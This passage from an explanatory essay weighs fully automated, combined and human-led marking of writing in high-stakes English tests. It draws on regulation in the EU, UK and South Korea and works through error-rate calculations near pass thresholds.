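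These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety rules.

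Immigration authorities control which tests they accept and what scores they require. The UK Home Office's list of approved tests has included a version of PTE Academic, so a mostly automated writing score can already determine whether someone gets a British visa. The B2 rule for Skilled Workers specifies the score applicants need but not how likely they are to wrongly pass or fail because of marking errors. An authority could require test providers to report wrong passes and wrong fails at B2.

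South Korea may move in the opposite direction from England. Jung (2026), in *Korea considers using AI to grade CSAT essay answers*, reports that the National Education Commission wants to add essay questions to the university entrance exam and is considering AI to mark them. The commission expects to complete its plan in March 2027. A senior official suggested that AI could address public worries about fairness, which Ofqual cites as a reason against AI marking. Critics replied that the objectivity of AI marking depends on how developers design the system.

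### The case for a program alone

The obvious advantages of automated marking are speed and cost. The best argument for its fairness is that the same program marks every candidate, whereas two equally good candidates can get different results from human examiners because one examiner is stricter. If the program is too harsh or too lenient, the provider can also correct it for everyone at once, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of people.

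If a program that marks every candidate underrates a certain style, it does so for everyone who writes that way, and retaking the test may not help. In the two-task example, a candidate who deserves 6.5 has a 32% chance of failing. If the errors are independent between attempts, the chance of failing twice is 10%. But if they come from a stable reaction to the person's writing, those who fail once will keep failing. A new examiner at each attempt offers at least some protection against this.

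Random error creates the reverse problem, whether a person or a machine marks the essay. Someone who deserves 6.0 and takes the test three times has a 68% chance of getting 6.5 at least once (own calculation), so candidates who can afford several attempts have an advantage. More accurate scoring would reduce that advantage.

The argument for scoring by program alone therefore depends on error data that providers mostly don't publish. Martin reports that Sarah Hughes, Pearson's director of assessment, research and validity, argued at the company's November 2026 event that AI belongs in a test only where it makes the test stronger. By that standard, the provider would have to show that the program's rates of wrong results, overall and for each group, are no worse than an examiner's. Lower marking costs wouldn't be enough. University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments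 Reliable Enough?* summarises a 2026 dissertation which found that automated language assessment still has significant shortcomings, especially where results have decisive consequences.

### Combining a program with an examiner

ETS long argued for combining human and automated scoring. In an older description of e-rater's use in TOEFL and the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, it said that joint scoring brings measurement benefits and "ensur[es] that a human reader stays in the loop". An examiner can notice when an essay makes no sense, and the program doesn't get tired.

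If the examiner and the program are both unbiased and their errors are independent, a simple average of their scores has an error variance equal to a quarter of the sum of their error variances. The average is therefore more accurate than the examiner alone only if the program's error variance is less than three times the examiner's. For example, if the examiner's error is 0.40 bands and the program's is 0.70, the average still has an error of 0.40, but giving the examiner three quarters of the weight would lower it to 0.35. If the examiner's error were 0.28, an equal average with the same program would raise the error to 0.38 (own calculation).

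Scarce examiners are better used to mark the scripts closest to the cut score than to give a second mark only after a large disagreement, because near the cut an error of half a band is enough to change the result. In the group where half deserve to pass, the two-task program would give 34% of candidates a 6.0 or 6.5, and those candidates include 77% of its wrong results (own calculation). The examiners wouldn't correct all of these errors.

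However, an English test has many cut scores. One university requires 6.0, another 7.0, and a visa office 5.5, so almost every candidate is close to a cut that matters to someone. The provider could ask candidates which score they need, though many would name several. Joanna Williamson makes the more general point that human review can easily cancel the savings that made automation attractive. Reviewers may also drift towards the program's score if they see it first, which would save time but remove most of the protection.

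### The case for keeping examiners

Ofqual describes exams as a social contract in which students expect trained people to judge their work. An examiner can recognise an original argument or an unusual but effective structure, and can be questioned after a complaint. But examiners, like automated scorers, can't fully explain why they gave an essay a 6.5, and their explanations may also come after the decision. Examiners aren't necessarily more accurate, and LanguageCert's trial suggests that a program trained on a provider's own scripts may make fewer large errors than a single examiner.

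Even so, human marking has two advantages. Someone is responsible for the mark, and a second person can reconsider it on the same terms. Human marking also maintains the expertise that every program depends on. If examiners stop marking, a provider will eventually lack people who can produce new reference scores, judge appeals or notice that the program has drifted. Joanna Williamson lists this loss of expertise among the risks of automation, along with teaching aimed at the program and a narrower idea of what good writing is.

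A provider can keep examiners in charge and use an automated scorer to check their scores. If an examiner has an error of 0.28 bands and the scorer has an error of 0.52, their scores would differ by more than one band on about 9% of writing tests (own calculation), and those tests would get a second reading. Most of these disagreements would be due to the scorer's mistakes, but the scorer could not lower a candidate's score without a person's agreement.
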